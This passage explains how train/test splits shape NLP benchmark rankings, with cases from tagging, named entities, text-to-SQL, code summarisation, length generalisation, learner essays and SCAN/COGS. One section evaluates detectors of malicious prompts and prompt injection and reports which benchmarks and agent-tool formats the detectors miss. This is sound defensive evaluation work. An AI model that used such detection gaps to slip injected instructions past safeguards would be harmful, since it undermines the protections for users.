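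They fitted a two-level Bayesian model, which starts from broad assumptions and updates them with data, to the differences between each pair of taggers. Within a corpus, the 200 differences scatter around that corpus's true difference, and they are correlated because the training sets overlap. The true differences for separate corpora scatter around a general average. The model estimates how a pair would compare on a further corpus, giving the probabilities that the first tagger is better, that the second is better, or that they are practically equivalent. For accuracy per word, "equivalent" meant within about 0.2 percentage points.

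Stanford and LAPOS had an 82% probability of being equivalent. Collins, LAPOS and Stanford, which were published over a span of nine years, ranked equally. TnT ranked below them, NLP4J above them, and Flair above NLP4J. On words absent from the training data, however, Stanford had a 77% probability of beating LAPOS.

The finding of equivalence depends heavily on those 0.2 points. Stanford's lead on the predefined split was 0.13 points, so it would count as equivalence even if it were real. Szymański and Gorman chose the width to match the confidence intervals in the earlier experiment, but they recommend basing it on how often human annotators disagree or how many errors are acceptable in the eventual application.

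The probabilities also warrant some caution because the model learned from only two corpora, both from the same newspaper. It gave TnT a 16% chance of beating Flair, although Flair led by more than a point on both corpora. That 16% probably reflects the difficulty of generalising from two corpora more than TnT's accuracy.

### Named entities and small datasets

In *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022) redrew the splits for named entity recognition, the task of finding items such as names, dates and amounts in text. They trained three widely used software libraries on ten random splits of the OntoNotes data, again shuffling sentences. The table gives the F1 scores.

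| F1 over ten splits | spaCy | SparkNLP | Stanza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 92.19 | 90.41 | 89.09 |
| Mean | 90.77 | 90.04 | 88.34 |
| Lowest | 87.98 | 89.60 | 87.77 |
| Standard deviation | 1.17 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

SparkNLP never fell below 89.60, so on spaCy's worst split it must have won by at least 1.6 points. On spaCy's best split, spaCy must have won by at least 1.7. A paper that happened to use either split alone would have reported a clear winner. Over all ten, a paired t-test found no significant difference between the two, while both were significantly better than Stanza. (Every new split also meant a new training run, so some of spaCy's spread may come from the randomness of training and not from the data.)

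Rankings are much less stable when there is little data and the systems are close. Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, studied software that divides words into meaningful parts, in 11 languages. For each of several small dataset sizes, they drew 50 datasets from the same pool of words, ranked seven models on the first, and counted how often that ranking recurred. The full ranking appeared in 2% to 56% of the 50 datasets. The 50 include the first dataset, so 2% means that none of the other 49 reproduced its ranking.

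That lowest figure came from Russian datasets of 2,000 words. The model that won on the first dataset was the best on only 12% of the 50 datasets. But the top five models scored within a point of each other on that first dataset, and requiring seven systems to stay in exactly the same order is a strict test. On Zulu datasets of at least 1,000 words, the first winner was also the best almost every time.

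*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* found far more stable rankings on the same task, partly because its best model was about 12 F1 points ahead of the next. Rankings from random splits matched those on fresh samples 91% of the time, once the researchers treated two nearly tied models as interchangeable. A tester should therefore look at each pair of systems, since a single figure for the whole ranking can be low just because two systems are nearly tied.

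### What a reshuffle leaves unchanged

Redrawing a split shows whether a ranking depends on one division of the data. It can't show how the systems would perform on different data, because every new test set comes from the same collection. If all 10,000 abusive and harmless posts come from a gaming forum, reshuffling them won't show how well the systems would detect abuse on other sites.

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam also ran tests that go beyond this limit. When they trained the three libraries only on news and tested them on telephone conversations, F1 ranged from 52 to 67, compared with 83 to 89 on news. The ranking also changed. SparkNLP was slightly ahead of Stanza on news but four points behind it on telephone conversations, and spaCy, which had the best average over the random splits, came last on both. In another test, they replaced the names of countries, cities and similar places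 with generated Irish ones and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Stanza's F1 on such names fell from 95 to 68. None of this was visible in the random splits, where Stanza's scores varied by little more than a point.

This is why Søgaard and colleagues objected to using random splits to forecast performance. A stable ranking over random splits is still useful to a researcher comparing a new method with an old one on this kind of text, but it is of little use to the owner of the parenting forum.

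### Overlapping splits are not separate experiments

Twenty random splits provide less evidence than twenty new datasets would. With 10,000 posts and an 80–10–10 division, any two test sets share about 100 of their 1,000 posts, and any two training sets share about 6,400 of their 8,000. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of a score averaged over K splits:

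Var = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) τ

Here σ² is the variance of the score from one split, and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits, which measures how much they vary together. As the number of splits grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches τ. A common approximation is τ ≈ tσ², where t is the share of the data used for testing.

For a classifier with 90% accuracy on 1,000 posts, the standard error from one split is about 0.95 points. Twenty independent tests would reduce it to 0.21. With overlapping splits and t = 0.1, the formula gives 0.36, and even an unlimited number of splits would reduce it only to 0.30. A t-test that treats the splits as independent, like the one in the named entity study, will therefore tend to overstate the certainty of its result.

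Eve and colleagues found that extra splits can help more than this approximation suggests. They fine-tuned language models to rate reviews and trained networks to classify medical images, holding out 20% of the data for testing. The approximation implies that using twenty splits helps as much as making the test set about four times larger, but the best measured gain on real data was equivalent to making it about eleven times larger. Models trained on different subsets make partly different mistakes, which average out.

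They also offer a way to decide when to stop drawing new splits. After three splits, the tester takes the items that two splits both tested and measures the correlation between the two models' errors on them. Averaging this correlation over the pairs of splits and multiplying by t gives the redundancy, ω. Using K splits is then equivalent to using a test set roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω) times larger. For twenty splits, this is about ten times larger if ω is 0.05, but about four times larger if ω is 0.2, and most of that gain comes from the early splits.

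Even with a more precise average, "better" can mean different things. In one of the review experiments, BERT had a slightly higher average score than XLM-RoBERTa, yet XLM-RoBERTa won on roughly 70–85% of single splits and occasionally failed to learn at all. Someone who will train a model once and can check the result might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa, while someone who retrains automatically every week might not.

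Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose counting wins across random splits to estimate the probability that system A outscores system B, with a confidence interval. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so that luck is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, so that the advantage is large enough to matter. In simulations with 50 splits, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing average scores against a fixed margin, set to match typical published gains, missed about 90%.

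The rule gives a different result for the taggers than counting significant trials does. On the Penn Treebank, if there were no ties, Stanford outscored LAPOS in 18 of 20 trials, which gives an interval of roughly 0.75 to 1, and would pass. On OntoNotes, LAPOS won 14 of 20, which gives an interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and would narrowly fail. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because the splits overlap. Still, a report that gave only the number of significant Penn Treebank trials, 1 of 20, would mislead most readers.

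### The cost of retraining

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of splits. Training six taggers on twenty splits of each of two corpora takes 240 runs, and Gorman and Bedrick needed a computing grid for Flair alone. Choosing each model's settings afresh on every split takes far longer. Bouthillier and colleagues put the time for 100 repetitions at 1,070 hours with fresh tuning each time and 21 hours with a single round of tuning. They recommend that most researchers tune once, provided that they vary everything else, including the split, the starting weights and the order of the training data.

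With ten training runs per system, using ten splits once each will usually test a ranking better than using one split ten times. Many researchers instead save effort by keeping one split and varying only the random starting weights. In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, however, the choice of data caused more variation than anything else, and starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Even 100 repetitions that varied only the starting weights were no more informative than about two repetitions with everything redrawn and retuned.

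Retraining the largest language models is impractical, but a tester can still resample the test items. The bootstrap draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and recomputes every score from the stored answers, which takes almost no computation. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, did this 2,000 times to see which leaderboard ranks were stable. Separate paired tests could distinguish 55 of its 78 pairs of systems, and one pair that they could not distinguish differed by 4.7 points. *XREPOTEST* (2026), which tests how well 14 language models write software tests, resampled its results 10,000 times in each of 25 settings. The leading model's confidence interval lay entirely above the runner-up's in only ten of them.

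Resampling the test set shows only how much the ranking depends on which items are in the test. The models aren't retrained, so it can't show whether a different draw of training data would have reversed the ranking, as happened with spaCy and SparkNLP. That doesn't matter to a buyer choosing between two finished models, but a researcher who claims that one training method is better than another still has to retrain.

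## Holding out templates, lengths, dates and sources

To test how a classifier handles posts that are longer, newer or from a different forum, the tester has to build that difference into the split. This is called a biased split. The simplest kind divides the data by a property already recorded for every item, so it needs no algorithm.

The tester first identifies how the data is expected to change in use. Suppose the website is about to moderate forums it has never handled. The tester then chooses a recorded property that can represent this change, in this case the forum's name, and puts all posts from one forum on the same side of the split. If even a few posts from a held-out parenting forum stay in the training data, the model can learn vocabulary that the tester meant to withhold. The tester also keeps back some posts from the training forums as an in-distribution test. Without it, a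 score of 78% on parenting posts could mean that the model lost 12 points because of the change of forum, or that it does no better on the forums it was trained on.

Choosing the property to split on is hard because it is only a proxy for the difference being tested. A split by date tests a model on new slang only if the slang changed between the dates. A split by length may also separate users, since a few people may have written most of the longest posts.

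### Dividing database questions by query

Text-to-SQL systems turn English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The usual splits assign each question-query pair separately, so the same query can appear in both training and test with differently worded questions. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, compared this "question split" with a "query split" on eight datasets.

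The first step in making a query split is to replace the names and numbers in each query with placeholders. The queries for states bordering Texas and states bordering Massachusetts then become identical. Matching queries form one group, which goes at random to training, development or test together with all its questions.

They also built a baseline that can only choose a query template from the training data and fill in the blanks. It can't produce a new kind of query, so it must score zero on the query split. The table gives the percentage of correct queries on the question split and then on the query split.

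| System | Advising | ATIS | GeoQuery | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-filling baseline | 80 → 0 | 46 → 0 | 57 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Network that can copy words from the question | 70 → 0 | 51 → 32 | 71 → 20 | 81 → 74 |
| Network that builds the query as a tree | 46 → 2 | 46 → 23 | 62 → 31 | 63 → 54 |
| Network trained with added paraphrases | 41 → 1 | 45 → 17 | 66 → 40 | 76 → 70 |

The baseline beat every neural network on the question split of Advising, a set of students' questions about courses. The ranking could also change between splits. The copying network beat the paraphrase network by five points on GeoQuery's question split, but got only half as many queries right as the other on the query split.

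How far scores fell depended on how repetitive the data was. Advising has about 22 questions for each distinct query, while Academic has 1.1, so on Academic the two splits are almost the same. On the Advising query split, 675 of the copying network's 705 answers were queries of a kind it had already seen, with at most the names changed. (At 22 questions per query, those 705 test questions probably cover only about 30 distinct queries, so the margin of error is wider than the number of questions suggests.)

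The result also depends on what counts as the same query. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the comparison on ATIS and GeoQuery with the answers written as logical formulas instead of SQL, and the query split made little difference. Formulas follow the wording of the question more closely than SQL does. For example, "what state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share one SQL query but have different formulas. The researchers think formulas encourage models to learn how parts combine. A simpler explanation is that many test formulas were nearly identical to formulas in training, so the split did not really hold them out.

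Later researchers have defined the groups more broadly. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also masks the names of tables and columns, so that two queries with the same structure can't be split between the training and test sets just because they concern different tables. The Spider dataset holds out whole databases, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022). *TrustSQL* (2024) puts familiar and unfamiliar query structures in the same test set and labels them, so one training run gives a score for each.

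The question split is still appropriate when a dataset already covers everything that users will ask, because the only thing left to test is whether the system copes with new wording. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting results on both the question split and the query split. Many queries in a query split are new combinations of familiar clauses, and researchers also test such combinations with splits designed for that purpose.

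### Dividing code by project and by date

A date is the most natural property to split on when a model will be trained now and used later. *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied models that write comments for program code or suggest names for it. None of 18 earlier papers on these tasks had split by date; 15 had shuffled code from many projects together, and four had held out whole projects.

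Each kind of split matches a different user. Shuffling suits a developer who has written comments for half of a project and wants a model to fill in the rest. Holding out projects suits a developer whose project has no comments. A developer who wants suggestions while writing new code needs a model trained on earlier code, including earlier code from the same project, and only a split by date tests that. The split by date used code from before 2019 for training, code from 2019 for development and code from 2020 for testing.

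To make the comparison fair, the researchers used 50,879 examples in every training set and removed test items with exact copies in the training data. For each pair of splits, they also scored the models on the items shared by both test sets, so a difference in scores can't come from one test having easier items. The table gives these paired results. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the generated comment matches the real one, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the F1 columns compare suggested names with real ones.

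| Training sets compared | Best comment model (BLEU) | Code2Vec, names (F1) | Code2Seq, names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled / whole projects held out | 58.1 / 14.1 | 57.9 / 16.7 | 46.5 / 33.0 |
| Shuffled / split by date | 65.6 / 56.3 | 63.7 / 56.2 | 46.9 / 42.9 |
| Whole projects held out / split by date | 14.3 / 56.1 | 13.0 / 53.9 | 28.8 / 40.6 |

Splitting by date lowered the comment model's score by about nine points, while holding out projects lowered it by 44. For a developer who works on one project for years, the usual shuffled test therefore somewhat overestimated the model's performance, and the cross-project test greatly underestimated it.

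Which naming model performed better also depended on the split. Code2Vec picks a name from those in its training data, which works well when that data includes the project being tested. Code2Seq assembles names from parts, and performed better on projects absent from its training data.

The cut-off date has to apply to labels as well as inputs. In defect prediction, where a model guesses which changes to a program introduced a bug, a change from 2018 may not have been found faulty until 2020. In the training data for a model trained as of 2019, that change should be labelled as sound, because the fault was not yet known. If the model is pretrained, its pretraining text should also predate the test. A single cut-off date gives only one measurement, so moving the date forward a year at a time would help show whether the nine-point loss is typical.

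### Holding out longer and deeper computations

Testers can also hold out lengths, provided they measure the right length. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, such as adding 1 to the square of twice 2 and keeping the last digit. One model wrote all its working in a single growing text, a method called chain of thought. The other, a recursive model, opened a fresh text for each sub-problem and passed only the answer back.

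The researchers split the examples by the length of the full working, called the trace, rather than the length of the expression. A short expression can contain a function that calls itself many times, so its length is a poor measure of the work required. Training examples had traces of up to 595 tokens (words, digits or symbols), and the test included much longer ones. A separate split had up to ten levels of nested calls in training and deeper nesting in the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the length split.

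| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 (within the training range) | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3–5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

The first row is the in-distribution test, in which both models were nearly perfect on new expressions within the training range. The failures in later rows therefore can't be explained by a model not having learned the task. The researchers trained both models until they scored at least 99% on this test, so their similar scores here are partly by design. Most answers are a single digit, so scores near 10% are about what guessing would achieve.

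The nested-call split produced a gentler decline for chain of thought, and the recursive model's accuracy stayed high.

Yang and colleagues argue that the chain-of-thought model learns shortcuts from parts of the trace that are irrelevant to the current sub-problem. The length split alone can't establish this, because both models track word order by learning a separate set of numbers for each position in the text. A model whose training texts end at around 600 tokens hasn't learned the numbers for position 1,000, so it could fail there whatever rule it has learned. The recursive model largely avoids this problem, since no sub-problem in its training data was longer than 115 tokens. Its accuracy dropped clearly only on traces more than five times the threshold, where it was 76.4%. Excluding examples with sub-problems longer than any in training raised that to 85.0%, which is consistent with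 the same problem.

A different test in the same paper gives better evidence for shortcuts. The researchers built training examples in which a value visible in the full trace always equalled the answer, then broke this link in the test examples while drawing the sub-expressions in the same way as before. In one version, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. A split that changes one relationship is much easier to interpret than a split by length, which changes several things at once. Rerunning the length split with another method of encoding position would help separate the two explanations.

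### Leaving out one dataset at a time

For many tasks the most important change is a new source of data, and researchers can often collect several datasets that other people have built. Holding out just one of them would make the result depend heavily on which one it was, and leave-one-dataset-out avoids that. With K datasets D₁ to D_K, the score for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is a model trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. The procedure requires K training runs, which take minutes for a simple classifier but can be impractical for a large network.

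Max Fomin of the security company Zenity used this procedure in *When Benchmarks Lie* to test classifiers of malicious prompts. A language model first processes each prompt, and the classifier then computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, the numbers produced during that processing. The collection contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Fomin merged two datasets that were built in the same way, leaving 17 to hold out one at a time.

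The fall in AUC from 0.997 on the official test sets to 0.912 with the tested dataset left out came from a classifier built on the model Llama-3.1-8B. In five-fold cross-validation, where every fold mixes all the sources, the same classifier scored 0.996. Across four language models, *When Benchmarks Lie* puts the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out at 8.0 to 16.5 points. (The AUCs that it prints for the smallest model, 0.998 and 0.829, differ by 16.9, so one of those figures is slightly off.)

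The six official test sets let readers compare accuracy source by source. The two accuracy columns use different items from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Share malicious (%) | Accuracy, official test (%) | Accuracy, dataset left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
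| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

Accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6% across the 17 datasets, and an average hides most of this variation. Accuracy could also depend heavily on the underlying language model. In one all-malicious dataset, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the prompts, while the one built on the smallest model caught none.

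The spread across sources also widens the margin of error. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC of 0.912, which would be right for more prompts from the same 17 sources. For a user with a new source, the sample size is the 17 sources, not the 105,000 prompts. The sources' accuracies have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so their mean of 80.6% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Even that margin assumes the 17 are a random sample of the sources a user might meet, but they are the ones that were public.

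### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin suspects that the classifier takes a shortcut by recognising the style of Enron emails. Every email in the Enron collection is harmless, so that style is enough to label them correctly, even if the classifier hasn't learned to detect attacks. This works in cross-validation because the training data includes other Enron emails. When the Enron collection is held out, the classifier has to judge those emails by their content.

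The datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. It used activations that a second network had converted into a long list of more interpretable features. On the raw activations, which produced the AUC of 0.912, the source classifier's accuracy was 89.1%.

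A program that used the shortcut perfectly would recognise every dataset and give each prompt the more common label in its dataset, ignoring what the prompt asked for. A rough calculation from the dataset sizes and class shares that Fomin lists suggests it would be right about 90% of the time. The real classifier was right on 81.8% of prompts when each dataset was held out in turn.

That a classifier could use a shortcut doesn't prove that it does, however. If it did, removing the information about the source ought to help, and Fomin tried seven remedies of this general kind:

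- Training the network so that its features did not reveal the dataset raised average accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.4 points, with large swings between runs.
- Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference.
- Four ways of reweighting the training data, by dataset size, type of attack or class, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and 0 points.
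- Switching off 22 features that looked like shortcuts, in a classifier built on another language model, gained 0.7 points.

These are changes in accuracy, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but none of them solved the problem. Deleting the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another. Fomin concludes that the signals for "which dataset" and "is it malicious" partly overlap, so removing one damages the other. In a separate test, removing 14 shortcut features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

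A more ordinary explanation for part of this is that the datasets contain different kinds of malicious prompt. Some collect requests for harmful information, and others collect attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. A classifier may fail on a left-out dataset because it wasn't trained on that kind of prompt. Fomin also left out whole categories at once. Without either dataset of harmful requests in training, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on each had helped with the other. When the three datasets of instructions hidden in outside material such as emails were all left out, accuracy on them barely changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%, so they apparently have little in common that the classifier could use.

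### Eleven datasets with only one class

This shortcut exists partly because of how the collection was assembled. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, and together they supply 61% of the prompts. For those prompts, recognising the source is enough to predict the label. A company that trains on its own traffic, with both kinds of prompt from the same users, might see a much smaller gap.

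Fomin checked this by looking only at the datasets that contain both classes. On five of them, the weighted gap in accuracy was 12.5 points. Including the sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, raised it to 41.1. The larger figure can't belong to the main classifier, because that classifier was right on 63.1% of BIPIA with BIPIA held out. Its gap there is therefore at most 36.9 points, and a weighted average of gaps smaller than 41.1 can't equal 41.1. The figure probably comes from another configuration, since some that Fomin tried scored below 15% on BIPIA. The 12.5 may come from there too, so it isn't safe to rely on.

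The table of official test sets is safer evidence. Four of its six datasets mix malicious and benign prompts. Accuracy fell by 25.4 and 18.0 points on two of these, but by only 1.2 and 2.5 on the other two. Knowing that a prompt comes from a half-malicious dataset doesn't reveal its label, so the two large falls can't come from recognising the dataset alone. They could still come from quirks within the dataset, for example if one team wrote all its malicious prompts in one style. The objection therefore weakens the headline number but doesn't fully explain the gap.

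One-class datasets also have no AUC of their own, because the AUC compares the scores of malicious prompts with those of harmless ones. Fomin therefore computed a single AUC from the pooled scores of all 17 classifiers, although they may not score on the same scale. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling very risky because it can make the estimate far too low. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes one way this happens. Leaving out an all-malicious dataset raises the share of harmless prompts in the training data, and leaving out an all-harmless one lowers it.

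In this collection, 41% of the remaining prompts are malicious when Mosscap is left out, compared with 52% when a harmless dataset of similar size is left out. A useless classifier that used the malicious share of its training data as the score for every prompt would therefore score Mosscap's attacks below the harmless prompts, and look worse than guessing. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should remove much of this effect, but some of the 8.4 points may still be an artefact of pooling. The mixed datasets each have their own AUC, and these ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

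Accuracy has a similar weakness, because it depends on the cut-off score above which the classifier labels a prompt malicious. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the best cut-off varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from a poor cut-off rather than a failure to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. A user with a few hundred labelled prompts from the new source could correct the cut-off without retraining the classifier.

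### Making sure the held-out source is new

When a dataset is left out, copies of its prompts can remain in the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless, which would slightly inflate the left-out scores for harmless prompts. A tester should group duplicates across sources before starting. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) do this in *Gate AI*, a vendor's report on a detector of malicious prompts, as a check alongside ordinary cross-validation on 16 public benchmarks. They keep texts on the same side of the split if at least about 80% of their short character sequences match. They also leave out one benchmark at a time before each release, and found that the detector scored far lower on one built around role play than on the rest. However, their headline F1 of about 98.6% comes from folds that mix all 16 sources.

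A test of whether a detector generalises needs new kinds of harmless prompts as well as new kinds of attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out one family of attacks at a time and reported that its detector caught 99.98% of them on average, with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts in training and test came from the same pool, so a detector that had only learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else could have scored just as well. Measuring the false alarm rate on other harmless prompts would have required holding out a source of those too.

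Testers can't retrain finished detectors with a source left out. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors on BIPIA and on two benchmarks made from the data that AI agents receive when they use software tools. With each detector set to flag 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, one of the agent benchmarks. PIGuard's published training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

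The rankings also changed between benchmarks. Liu measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so a detector's rank on one was almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. Between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28. False-alarm rates were more consistent, with a tau of 0.67. A buyer could use one agent benchmark to predict which detectors would raise the fewest false alarms on the other, but not which would catch the most attacks.

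The form of the training text seems to have mattered more than its exact wording. PIGuard's training data included 53 of 62 attack texts from another collection, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed the texts inside tool data, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. The best detector on both agent benchmarks had no training text in common with any of the three, as far as a search for exact copies could show, but its developers had trained it on inputs of the same general form. So for this task, a held-out dataset in a familiar format may be a much easier test than it appears.

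### Learner essays from nine collections

The same procedure gives a similar result on a task unrelated to security. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained classifiers to judge how well an essay's writer knows a foreign language, on the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2. The data were 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, and the classifiers used a language model's activations, as in Fomin's study. They scored the classifiers by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance agreement. An error of two levels counts four times as heavily as an error of one.

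The average kappa was 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections, and 0.379 when the tested collection was left out of training. This is a fall of 35%, although the paper reports 37.9%.

Both tests also included a crude baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. Its kappa fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so part of the drop affects even a method that has no information about topic or style. The language models' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, which means most of their advantage did not carry over to a new collection.

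It is hard to say why it didn't, because the collections differ in many ways. Leaving out the only Arabic collection removes a language, a university, a set of essay topics and a group of raters together. The range of levels differs too. In the Italian collection, 775 of 806 essays are at A2 or B1, and kappa tends to be lower when nearly all essays are at the same level, even if the errors are no larger. English and Portuguese each have two collections, so a tester could train on one and test on the other in the same language, which would show how much of the loss comes from differences other than language.

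Choosing a classifier by its in-distribution score would also have been a mistake here. The best classifier on the mixed test had a kappa of 0.740 on that test but only 0.473 on left-out collections. Another, built on a language model less than a tenth of the size, had a lower kappa on the mixed test, 0.640, but a higher one on left-out collections, 0.520.

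## Testing new combinations of familiar parts

A test item can be new even if the training data contains every part of it. In the inflection tests, for example, a system had to produce the past tense of "see" after training on another form of "see" and on the past tense of "sit". Researchers call the ability to handle such items compositional generalisation. People depend on it all the time. For instance, anyone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". To test for this ability, testers keep chosen combinations out of the training data but leave their parts in.

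### SCAN and "jump twice"

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). Its dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands in very simple English with the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump thrice" corresponds to JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" to LTURN JUMP. A small set of rules generates all the commands from only 13 words, so a model that has learned the rules can carry out any command.

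Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, on four splits. In the "jump" split, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, alongside commands such as "walk twice". The network is then tested on "jump twice".

| Split | Training data | Test data | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | the other 20% | 99.8 |
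| Turn left | "turn left" only on its own, other commands in all combinations | combinations with "turn left" | 90.3 |
| Length | commands that need up to 22 actions | commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 |
| Jump | "jump" only on its own, other commands in all combinations | combinations with "jump" | 1.2 |

The "jump" and "turn left" splits follow the same rule, but their scores differ by 89 points. Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to where each action appears in the training data. LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks were trained on examples that combine it with other actions. JUMP appeared only in the answer to the single word "jump".

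Arguably, a network in this position has little evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni acknowledged this and retrained a network with a few combinations of "jump" added. With 8 such commands it carried out 38.3% of the others, and with 32 it carried out 88.4%. So the network could generalise, but it needed more examples than they think a person would. In later work, which *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises, the same team instead held out rearrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". They found more successes but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

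A network with a high score can still fail in odd ways. One that did well on the "turn left" split could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

### A separate generalisation set in COGS

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests the same ability on more ordinary English. A model reads a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" and must write a logical formula that identifies the event, the eater and the food.

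Kim and Linzen generated the data from a grammar. The training set has 24,155 examples, and an in-distribution test set has 3,000 more sentences of the same kind. The generalisation set has 21,000 sentences, 1,000 for each of 21 gaps they deliberately left in the training data. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in the training data but as an object in the generalisation set, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog".

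Both tests use the same trained model, so one training run is enough to measure the generalisation gap. Three types of network scored 96–99% on the in-distribution test but averaged only 16–35% on the generalisation set. Retraining the same network with different random seeds also changed its generalisation score, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, so comparing networks on one run each would be unreliable.

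The total for the generalisation set covers 21 gaps. Eighteen are lexical, where a familiar sentence structure contains a word that has not appeared in that position before. The other three are structural. One requires the model to understand "The cake on the table burned" after training in which only objects had modifiers like "on the table", and the other two involve phrases nested more deeply than any in training. The networks scored zero or close to it on all three structural gaps.

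Since each gap has the same weight, a model that closed every lexical gap and no structural one would score 18/21, or 85.7%. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalisation in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates, so a total in the eighties may reflect little more than template filling. Testers should report lexical and structural results separately.

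In the structural results, some of the failure on deep nesting may be due to the length of the answers. Deeper nesting makes answers longer, and the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, struggled with long answers even on the in-distribution test, where it got only 13% of those longer than 95 tokens right.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

For SCAN and COGS, researchers chose the held-out combinations by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a measurement instead. They call the basic parts atoms and the combinations compounds. They argue that in a good test, the atoms should occur in nearly the same proportions in training and test, while the compounds should differ as much as possible. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?",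 then be tested on "Who produced Inception?"

They compare the two distributions with the Chernoff coefficient:

C_a(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖᵃ qₖ¹⁻ᵃ

Here pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training data, qₖ is its share in the test data, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If the two distributions are identical, each term is pₖ, and the coefficient is 1. If they do not overlap, every term is 0, and the coefficient is 0. The divergence is 1 minus the coefficient.

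Suppose the training data consists of the pairs ac and bd in equal numbers, and the test data of ad and bc. Each of the four letters makes up a quarter of the atoms on both sides. With a = 0.5, the coefficient for atoms is

4 × (1/4)^0.5 × (1/4)^0.5 = 1

so the atom divergence is 0. No test pair occurs in training, so the coefficient for compounds is 0 and the compound divergence is 1. By this measure, the split is perfect.

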